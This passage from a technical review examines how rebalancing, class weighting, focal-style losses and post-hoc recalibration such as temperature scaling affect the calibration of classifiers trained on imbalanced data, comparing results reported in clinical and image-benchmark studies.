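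Andersen and colleagues' diabetes network had a Brier score of 0.098 on the original data. Rebalancing raised the score to between 0.160 and 0.183, worse than the 0.120 from predicting the average risk for everyone. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.83 to between 0.80 and 0.82. Across ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model, the typical Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. Ranking improved most clearly in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, where under-sampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes and suggest that milder ratios may do less damage. A ratio of one rare case to four common ones would inflate the odds a quarter as much as equal class sizes.

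In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees, but not neural networks. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 scenarios. On average, no model trained on rebalanced data was better calibrated than the same type of model trained on the original data. When the outcome occurred in 2% of cases, rebalancing raised the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19.

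Carriero and colleagues then added the best-fitting constant to each model's log-odds, which removed only the average error. In the strongly imbalanced scenarios, over-sampling and SMOTE had also made most models' probabilities too extreme, which a constant cannot correct. When the outcome was very rare, support vector machines and random forests ranked cases slightly better after rebalancing, and a few of these models were also slightly better calibrated than the originals once the constant was added. Rebalancing can therefore be worthwhile if it improves ranking and the user corrects the prior afterwards.

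In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction and their consequences*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) proposed a formula that converts the outputs of a model trained on balanced data into probabilities for the original population. They tested it on logistic regression and tree-based models, using two kinds of simulated data and data from the International Stroke Trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

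A clinic that only needs to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones can usually get the same result as resampling by moving the decision threshold of a model trained without resampling. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, a clinical case study, found that resampling improved recall but overestimated positive cases. It defends resampling on the grounds that calibration matters little when a clinic only needs to separate the two groups.

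Researchers may also miss the damage because of how they resample. Intharah and colleagues examined 300 randomly chosen applications of SMOTE and estimated that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The test set is then balanced too, so inflated probabilities can look correct. It may also contain artificial cases that lie between training examples, which makes the model seem more accurate than it is.

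### Tree ensembles

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compares the methods on random forests and boosted trees, using five public datasets with imbalance factors from 1.9 to 70. The ECE here is the two-class version, based on rare-class probabilities:

| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 |
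| Over-sampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 |
| Under-sampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 |

Class weighting barely changed the average ECE, and the paper recommends it when calibrated probabilities are the goal. That advice does not apply to logistic regression, where weighting shifts the odds by the full weighting factor. The effect also varied between datasets. On 8,000 rows of census data, class weights raised the ECE from 0.022 to 0.039. Four of the five datasets were only mildly imbalanced, with imbalance factors of 1.9 to 3.2.

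The small effect probably also depends on how the trees work. The random forests kept splitting until each group of training cases contained a single class. A group with only rare cases gives a rare-class probability of 1 whatever weight those cases have, and copying a rare case likewise has little effect on such a tree. This would explain why over-sampling raised the Brier score of Andersen and colleagues' forest for low blood sugar only from 0.016 to 0.017. It may also explain why over-sampled random forests stayed calibrated in many of Carriero and colleagues' simulations, though not when they predicted deaths among 34,098 intensive-care patients.

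Under-sampling did the most harm on the dataset with an imbalance factor of 70, where it left only about 50 training cases and raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* attributes the damage mainly to the small sample, because a forest trained on a random balanced subset of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. However, that subset is itself an under-sampled training set, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the changed class prior. A classifier that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a probability of 0.5, and with 1.4% of cases in the rare class, its ECE would be 0.486. Both causes probably contribute, because balancing starts the probabilities far too high and 50 cases provide too little information to bring most of them down.

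Prior correction did not repair the boosted trees trained with SMOTE. Their ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096, and on the census data it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. This is partly because boosted trees had an ECE of 0.082 even on the original data, and correcting the prior cannot remove that error. The rise on the census data suggests that the correction was also too strong, and Andersen and colleagues' results support this. When they used boosted trees to predict undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, the expected intercept was −3.18. Over-sampling and under-sampling produced intercepts of −3.27 and −3.42, but SMOTE produced only −1.81, so the full correction would have made the SMOTE model's probabilities too low.

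### When an over-confident network gains

Li, Wang and Lu (2026) report in *Too Sure to Be Safe* that class weighting reduced overconfidence in neural networks that detect anomalies in the logs of large computer systems. Anomalies made up between 0.49% and 32% of each of their four datasets. Class weighting lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.996 to 0.718, and it also lowered the ECE and the Brier score. Over-sampling, under-sampling and balanced batches lowered the confidence of wrong predictions only slightly.

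Lower confidence in errors does not prove that calibration improved. In the clinic example, a perfectly calibrated classifier labels the 20 sick patients whom the blood test does not flag as healthy, with 97.6% confidence. Training on balanced data lowers this confidence to 82% but makes the probabilities wrong. Similarly, for a class with a 1% share, weights inversely proportional to class size would divide the odds by about 98, which lowers a confidence of 0.996 to 0.718.

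The ECE and Brier scores in this comparison are for anomalous logs. If Li, Wang and Lu selected these logs by their true class, as their description of the results suggests, raising the predicted anomaly probability for every log would improve both scores, even if it produced many false alarms. The improvement could still reflect better calibration, because overfitted networks do assign far too little probability to the rare class in the cases they miss.

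Whether weighting helps then depends on how large the original error is. Suppose a network's odds for a rare class are too low by a factor $c$, and weighting multiplies them by $w$. The new odds are off by a factor of $w/c$, which is a smaller error than before only if $w < c^2$. For unflagged patients, whose correct disease probability is 0.024, a weight of 9 would have the following effect:

| Disease probability without weighting | With weighting | Change in the error |
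|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | From 24 times too low to 2.7 times too low |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | From 2.4 times too low to 3.5 times too high |
| 0.024 | 0.18 | From correct to 7.6 times too high |

Any weighting harms a well-specified risk model, which is in the last row. An over-confident network may be in the first row, where weighting undoes part of the error, but the same weight could damage its other predictions. If the network already gave flagged patients the correct probability of 0.50, weighting would raise that to 0.90.

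Because of prior shift, the odds of a rare class are usually too low by a much larger factor on a balanced test set than on data with the original class shares. Weighting therefore helps far more often on balanced test sets, which is why class-balanced cross-entropy did almost as well as logit adjustment in Sarkar's comparison. That result is not evidence that weighting would help on data with the original class shares.

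Training a network for very long weakens the effect of weights. Once a network classifies an example correctly with a logit gap of $m$, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$. A weight of $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

so a weight of 100 is worth 4.6 units of the gap. That matters when the gaps are around 5, but hardly at all when they have grown to 50. By then the network is almost certain about nearly every input, with or without weights.

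Over-sampling and weighting can produce very different networks, although their ideal outputs are the same. On Muttenthaler and colleagues' long-tailed CIFAR-100, class weighting improved calibration but left accuracy very low, whereas class-balanced batches made calibration much worse, probably because the network memorised the repeated rare images. Two-stage training limits this memorisation by using balanced samples only for the last layer.

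A user who knows the weights can also undo their effect on an ideal network by dividing its predicted odds by the ratio of the weights. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) developed a method for recovering probabilities from networks trained with class weights and tested it on pneumonia detection.

### Weights that also depend on confidence

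Some losses weight each example by both the size of its class and the probability that the network gives to the true class. Fernando and Tsokos (2021) proposed one of these, the dynamically weighted balanced loss, which concentrates training on rare-class examples whose true class gets a low probability. They tested it on network intrusion data and images of skin lesions. The paper's title mentions confidence calibration, but its abstract reports good generalisation and does not give a calibration error.

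They also proved that the loss is "classification calibrated", meaning that it leads to the best possible class decisions if the network has unlimited data and can represent any function. The network's probabilities can still be miscalibrated, as they are with focal loss.

Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning*, multiply the loss on each example by

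$$\Omega = (e - f')^{\,0.75 - p_y}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$ and $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. Below a probability of 0.75, $f'$ is the class's share of the training data, and from 0.75 upwards it is 1 minus that share. Examples below 0.75 therefore get a weight above 1, and examples above it get a weight below 1.

The class share has almost no influence on this weight when there are many classes. In CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the most common class makes up 4.6% of the training images, so its weight differs from that of the rarest class by only about 1% at the same $p_y$. Both weights fall from about 2.1 at $p_y = 0$ to 0.87 at $p_y = 1$. On the usual benchmarks, the method therefore works mainly as a mild form of focal loss.

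Like focal loss, it does not have its minimum at the true probabilities. Jagati and colleagues show that the method multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

$$\Psi = \gamma^{\,0.75 - p_y}\,(1 - p_y \ln\gamma\,\ln p_y), \qquad \gamma = e - f'$$

Setting the expected slope to zero, as for focal loss, gives the ideal output. In the blood-test example, flagged patients get a disease probability of 0.53 instead of the correct 0.50, and unflagged patients get 0.059 instead of 0.024. This distortion is much smaller than that from full class weighting, but it still more than doubles the disease probability of unflagged patients.

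Jagati and colleagues measured only classification accuracy, so their results don't show whether rare-class probabilities became more accurate. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, their weights raised classification accuracy from 38.4% to 39.9% with ordinary cross-entropy and from 45.0% to 48.9% with Balanced Softmax. On ImageNet-LT, they report a rise from 41.6% to 45.6% with cross-entropy, but a separate test of the same setting gives 44.1%.

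The effect of such weights also depends on the network. According to *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), researchers have reported better calibration both from focal loss, which emphasises hard examples, and from inverse focal loss, which emphasises easy ones. Both findings can be right, because emphasising hard examples tends to lower a network's confidence and emphasising easy ones tends to raise it.

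## Is it better to regularise during training or to recalibrate afterwards?

Most of the remedies above require a new training run. Post-hoc recalibration instead adjusts a trained network's outputs, using a few parameters fitted on held-out data. It takes little compute, but it can use only the information left in the outputs, and the held-out data contain few examples of rare classes for the fit.

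### One temperature for every class

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The usual choice of $T$ minimises the log loss on held-out data. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik}$$

so the true classes' logits must add up to the total that the probabilities predict. This is a single condition on all held-out cases together, and common classes dominate it if they supply most of the cases.

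A prediction's confidence depends on the gaps $d_j$ between the highest logit and the others:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/T)}$$

Raising $T$ increases every term in the sum except the leading class's own, which stays at 1. A higher temperature therefore lowers the confidence of every prediction, and a lower one raises it. If a network is over-confident when it predicts common classes and under-confident when it predicts rare ones, any change of temperature improves calibration for one group and worsens it for the other.

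Temperature scaling can still raise the probability of a rare class that the network does not predict. In the blood-test example, the best temperature for the balanced population, 2.45, raises the disease probability of unflagged patients from 0.024 to the correct 0.18. But flagged patients stay at 0.50, although 90% of them are sick, because their two logits are equal and stay equal when divided by the temperature. Prior correction fixes both groups because it adds a constant to the log-odds instead of rescaling them.

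### A temperature for each predicted class

Class-wise temperature scaling, which Zhao and colleagues recommend, groups the held-out cases by predicted class and fits a temperature to each group. It uses the predicted class because the true class of a new case is unknown. The method can raise confidence in rare-class predictions while lowering it in common-class ones, and it never changes the predicted class.

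Fitting a separate temperature for each class requires more held-out data. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss in excess of the best possible shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}\,n}$, where $n$ is the number of held-out cases and $p_{\min}$ is the share that the network assigns to its least-predicted class. With 5,000 held-out images and a class that the network predicts 0.2% of the time, only ten images determine that class's temperature. If there were two classes and the network were perfectly calibrated on those predictions at a confidence of 0.88, sampling error alone would typically move the fitted confidence to between 0.74 and 0.95. With 1,000 predictions, the range would be 0.87 to 0.89. Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that limits how far each class's temperature can stray from a shared one. If the limit is tight, the amount of data needed no longer grows with the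 number of classes.

In their test on CIFAR-100, they cut half of the classes to about 23 training images each but kept 50 held-out images of every class. The rare classes thus had more than twice as many images for recalibration as for training, which seldom happens in practice. A single temperature improved calibration for predictions of the common classes but worsened it for predictions of the rare ones. Separate temperatures generally improved both.

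The pooled ECE sometimes favoured the single temperature anyway. Zhao and colleagues explain this with two equally large classes whose predictions fall into the same bin:

| | Accuracy | Confidence, one temperature | Confidence, separate temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Class 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With a single temperature, confidence is off by 0.08 in each class, but the errors cancel, so the ECE is zero. With separate temperatures, confidence is off by only 0.02 in each class, but in the same direction, so the ECE is 0.02.

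The gain was clearest when the direction of the error differed between classes. When 30% of the training images in half of the CIFAR-10 classes had random labels, the worst class had an ECE of 21.1%. A single temperature reduced it to 13.9% and separate temperatures to 5.5%. Vector scaling, which gives each class's logit its own multiplier and constant, reduced it to 4.4%. Its constants could also correct for a prior shift, which temperatures cannot. If a rare class with a training prior of 0.1 has a predicted probability of 0.40, the correct value for a balanced population is 0.86, but no temperature can raise it above 0.50. Vector scaling can, but it then changes predictions, and having two parameters per class makes it overfit more easily.

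### Other curves and their appetite for data

Panchenko and colleagues split examples by predicted class and fit any recalibration method to each group separately. They argue that minimising log loss over all classes at once favours treating the classes alike, even when a network has overfitted some more than others. Fitting each group separately avoids this.

They also propose "reduced" calibration, which recalibrates only the confidence, treating it as the probability that the prediction is right, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. This discards the network's own estimates for those classes. If a network with five classes gives a common class 0.60, a rare class 0.30 and the other three 0.033 each, the reduced method would give the rare class 0.10 even if the 0.60 needed no correction. Panchenko and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by dividing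 the remainder in proportion to the original probabilities.

Their test used a random forest and 60,000 synthetic cases in five classes, half of them held out. The table gives the change in error relative to the ordinary version of each method on the imbalanced dataset:

| Method | ECE, split by class | ECE, reduced | ECE, both | Class-wise error, split by class | Class-wise error, reduced | Class-wise error, both |
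|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −3% | +364% | +368% | −9% | +161% | +166% |
| Beta calibration | −52% | −40% | −50% | −22% | +29% | −5% |
| Isotonic regression | −25% | −50% | −52% | −14% | +26% | −12% |
| Histogram binning | −19% | −42% | −33% | −15% | +32% | −12% |

Beta calibration fits three numbers to turn a probability $q$ into new log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + a\log q - b\log(1-q)$$

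With $c = 0$ and $a = b$, this is temperature scaling for two classes, and with $a = b = 1$ it is a prior correction of size $c$. The extra parameters probably explain why it gained so much more than temperature scaling from the split by class. Reduced calibration alone lowered the ECE for three of the four methods but increased the class-wise error for all four, as expected from a method that does not distinguish between classes.

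The imbalance in this test was mild. The smallest class made up 10% of the cases and the largest 30%, so even the smallest had about 3,000 held-out cases. Some of the benefit did not come from imbalance, since splitting beta calibration by class reduced the ECE by 60% on the balanced version of the data. For a network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 held-out images, or 1,000 per class, splitting by class raised the ECE of isotonic regression by 38% and that of beta calibration by 15%. If 1,000 images per class are too few to fit a flexible curve, the handful available for a rare class are certainly too few.

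### Borrowing from common classes

The method in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* is for a held-out set with the same long tail as the training set and a balanced test set. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, holding out a fifth of the data leaves ten images of the rarest class. The method makes up for this scarcity with information from common classes:

1. Describe each class by the mean and spread of its feature vectors, as if they formed a bell-shaped cloud.
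2. Mix a small share of the mean and spread of similar common classes into those of each rare class. The default share is 0.2%.
3. Weight each held-out rare example by its density in the mixed cloud divided by its density in the original one, keeping the weight between 0.3 and 5. Common-class examples have a weight of 1.
4. Fit a single temperature to the weighted log loss.

If the mixed cloud is wider than the original, examples far from the centre count for more. The network often misclassifies these, so the fitted temperature rises. The results on balanced test sets, in per cent, are:

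| Dataset and imbalance factor | ECE, no scaling | ECE, ordinary temperature | ECE, weighted temperature | Class-wise error, no scaling | Class-wise error, ordinary temperature | Class-wise error, weighted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, 100 | 21.79 | 12.24 | 9.84 | 5.11 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, 10 | 8.39 | 2.23 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 10 | 20.38 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
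| ImageNet-LT | 10.18 | 6.72 | 3.45 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The weighting halves the ECE on ImageNet-LT but leaves the class-wise error almost unchanged. The method finds a better single temperature, which cannot correct errors that differ between classes. Its derivation also assumes that the probability of each class for a given image is the same in the long-tailed and balanced populations, but a prior shift changes this probability.

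Weighting held-out examples by the inverse of their class frequency is simpler than the full method and achieves much of its improvement over ordinary temperature scaling. For three networks on CIFAR-100-LT, the supplement to *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* reports ECEs of 1.90%, 2.45% and 2.18% with this weighting, 1.50%, 2.37% and 1.99% with the full method, and 2.50%, 3.43% and 3.81% with ordinary temperature scaling. The full method is also sensitive to how much it borrows. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, borrowing 0.5% instead of 0.2% lowered the ECE from 9.84% to 6.97%, but with a factor of 10, borrowing more than 0.3% made the network under-confident. Choosing the right share would require balanced held-out data, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

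### Regularised networks after recalibration

A regulariser and a temperature partly do the same job, so a fair comparison has to recalibrate both the regularised network and the ordinary one. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, reported such a comparison on house-number digits (SVHN), the two CIFAR datasets and a collection of newsgroup posts. The table gives ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs:

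| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 / 0.72 | 1.84 / 1.35 | 1.01 / 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 / 0.95 | 2.72 / 2.54 | 3.00 / 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 / 1.35 | 2.27 / 1.37 | 2.34 / 2.14 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20.82 / 3.11 | 5.85 / 5.22 | 3.82 / 3.77 |

Before scaling, both regularisers give better calibration than cross-entropy on all four datasets. After scaling, cross-entropy is better than both on every dataset, except that it ties with label smoothing on CIFAR-100. The regularisers had an advantage in the first comparison because Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation strengths by ECE on the test data. A third regulariser, which penalises the size of the logits, beat cross-entropy after scaling only on the newsgroup posts, with an ECE of 2.71%.

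Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost information. They recorded when each training image became, and stayed, correctly classified. Under cross-entropy, images that the network learned early ended up with larger top logits than those it learned late. Under label smoothing, the two groups had nearly the same top logits. Recalibration can rescale confidence, but it cannot separate an easy case from a hard one if both have the same confidence.

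Their ECE results only partly support this explanation. Histogram binning, which can fit a calibration curve of any shape, reduced the ECE of label smoothing on CIFAR-10 to 0.94%, close to the 0.74% of cross-entropy. Most of the 2.54% left after temperature scaling therefore came from the shape of the curve, which a single temperature could not correct. ECE also cannot show whether information was lost, because it does not measure how well a network separates cases. The log loss or the resolution term of the Brier score would be a better test.

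Regularisers also need held-out data, because their strength has to be tuned. The best label smoothing strength ranged from 0.01 on SVHN to 0.09 on CIFAR-100, and small changes could raise the ECE considerably. Testing each strength requires a full training run, whereas fitting a temperature takes moments and worked well with small held-out sets.

Wang and colleagues also tried an inverse focal loss, which emphasises easy examples:

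$$L = -(1 + p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

Networks trained with this loss were more over-confident than those trained with cross-entropy, but had lower ECE on both CIFAR datasets after temperature scaling. A network's over-confidence at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated it will be after recalibration.

### The comparison on long-tailed data

None of those datasets has a long tail. ImageNet-LT does, and the results of Liu, Rony and colleagues on it favour regularisation. After temperature scaling, every regularised network had a lower ECE than the cross-entropy network. Class adaptive label smoothing without scaling also had a lower ECE than the scaled cross-entropy network, so regularisation alone beat recalibration alone, and combining the two was best. The differences are small, the ECE figures pool all classes, and both the penalty and the temperature relied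 on a balanced validation set.

The most recent post-hoc results on long-tailed data come from Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. Their method ranks each prediction's confidence against those in a held-out set. With $q(x)$ for the rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the temperature is

$$T(x) = a\,\bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr) + b$$

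where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that minimise the held-out log loss. The least confident predictions get the highest temperature, and the predicted classes stay the same. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the ECEs in per cent were as follows:

| Network | No scaling | One temperature | Isotonic regression | AdaTS | Group calibration | FeatClip | Quantile-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
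| ResNet-50 | 48.6 | 44.3 | 27.2 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 45.8 | 40.5 | 25.9 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.9 | 34.1 | 23.6 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Vision Transformer, small | 50.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 35.6 | 29.7 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Vision Transformer, base | 52.5 | 49.2 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8.3 | 8.4 |

AdaTS averages the logits over several altered copies of an image, and group calibration treats groups of similar images separately. FeatClip, which caps large feature values, is the only close competitor to the quantile-adaptive method, but it changes predictions and sometimes lowered accuracy by four to six points on long-tailed data. At an imbalance factor of 10, the quantile-adaptive method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.4% to 3.8% on all five networks, compared with 19% to 24% without scaling.

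Chakraborty and colleagues' baseline for ordinary temperature scaling looks too weak. At a factor of 10, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of their ResNet-50 only from 19.5% to 19.2%, whereas *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* reports a drop from 20.4% to 2.5% at the same factor with a smaller ResNet. Chakraborty and colleagues also report ECE with equally filled bins. The two versions of ECE agree exactly for the unscaled ResNet-50, but after temperature scaling they are 19.2% and 11.2%. Changing the bins rarely makes so large a difference, so the two figures may come from different fits.

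Their results for ImageNet-LT are doubtful for another reason. Before scaling, four of the five networks have the same ECE on ImageNet-LT as on the balanced ImageNet, to two decimals. This suggests that the same networks, trained on the full dataset, were used for both. The ResNet-50's unscaled ECE of 3.7% is also far below the 10% to 28% that other researchers measured for 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet-LT.

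The quantile method sets the temperature using a prediction's confidence rank but not its class, so a rare-class and a common-class prediction with the same confidence get the same temperature. If rare-class predictions rank low and are under-confident, as they may be on a balanced test set, the method could make them even more under-confident. Chakraborty and colleagues report only pooled errors, so we cannot tell from their results whether this happens. They also tested more flexible temperature curves, but on CIFAR-100-LT calibration got slightly worse as the number of parameters increased, with an ECE of 8.37% for the straight line and 8.76% for ten segments.

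Training-time methods reach similar ECEs on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100. Uniform label smoothing and the two-stage method of Zhong and colleagues both gave ECEs below 5%, though with other networks and training recipes. The two approaches can also be combined, but Chakraborty and colleagues tested this only on the balanced CIFAR-100. Training a ResNet-50 with the Brier score as its loss lowered the ECE from 8.6% to 5.5%, and quantile-adaptive scaling lowered it further to 2.7%. The same scaling gave 2.6% on the ordinary cross-entropy network, so the Brier loss had no benefit after scaling, as in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons.

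### Decisions on rare classes

None of the temperature methods changes the predicted class, so recall on rare classes stays the same if a user accepts the most probable class. Recalibration can improve decisions only when they depend on the probability.

In *Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?*, Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2021) studied networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In the most imbalanced version of each task, one in six training images showed disease, compared with half of the test images. Before recalibration, the networks were under-confident about disease, as expected under prior shift, with ECEs of 21% and 32%. Recalibration reduced these to 3% and 8%.

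Rajaraman and colleagues then classified the test images with the default threshold of 0.5 and with a threshold tuned to give the best balance between precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall. They scored the results by accuracy and by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing:

| Task and threshold | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, recalibrated | Matthews coefficient, original | Matthews coefficient, recalibrated |
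|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, 0.5 | 74.2% | 81.2% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Eye disease, tuned | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Tuberculosis, 0.5 | 50.0% | 60.5% | undefined | 0.21 |
| Tuberculosis, tuned | 63.5% | 64.0% | 0.31 | 0.32 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original tuberculosis network classified every image as normal, so its coefficient is undefined. Recalibration helped significantly at this threshold, but the benefit disappeared once Rajaraman and colleagues tuned the threshold. This is because a recalibration curve that always rises keeps the images in the same order, so every threshold on the new probabilities corresponds to a threshold on the old ones. The tuned thresholds for the original networks were 0.21 and 0.16, close to the one-in-six share of diseased images in the training data. Prior correction would have set the threshold at that share without any held-out images.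 The researchers do not report which images they used to fit the curves and thresholds, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

However, a tuned threshold serves only one decision, while calibrated probabilities can be used for many. In the earlier example of the bank, a temperature of 1.36 would correct the fraud probability from 0.5% to 2%, so the bank would check these payments. Lowering the threshold from 1% to below 0.5% would have the same effect. But the right threshold depends on the possible loss: if a check costs 5 euros, it is 10% for a loss of 50 euros and 0.1% for a loss of 5,000. The bank can calculate each threshold from the costs if its probabilities are calibrated, but otherwise it would have to tune each one separately on scarce fraud cases.
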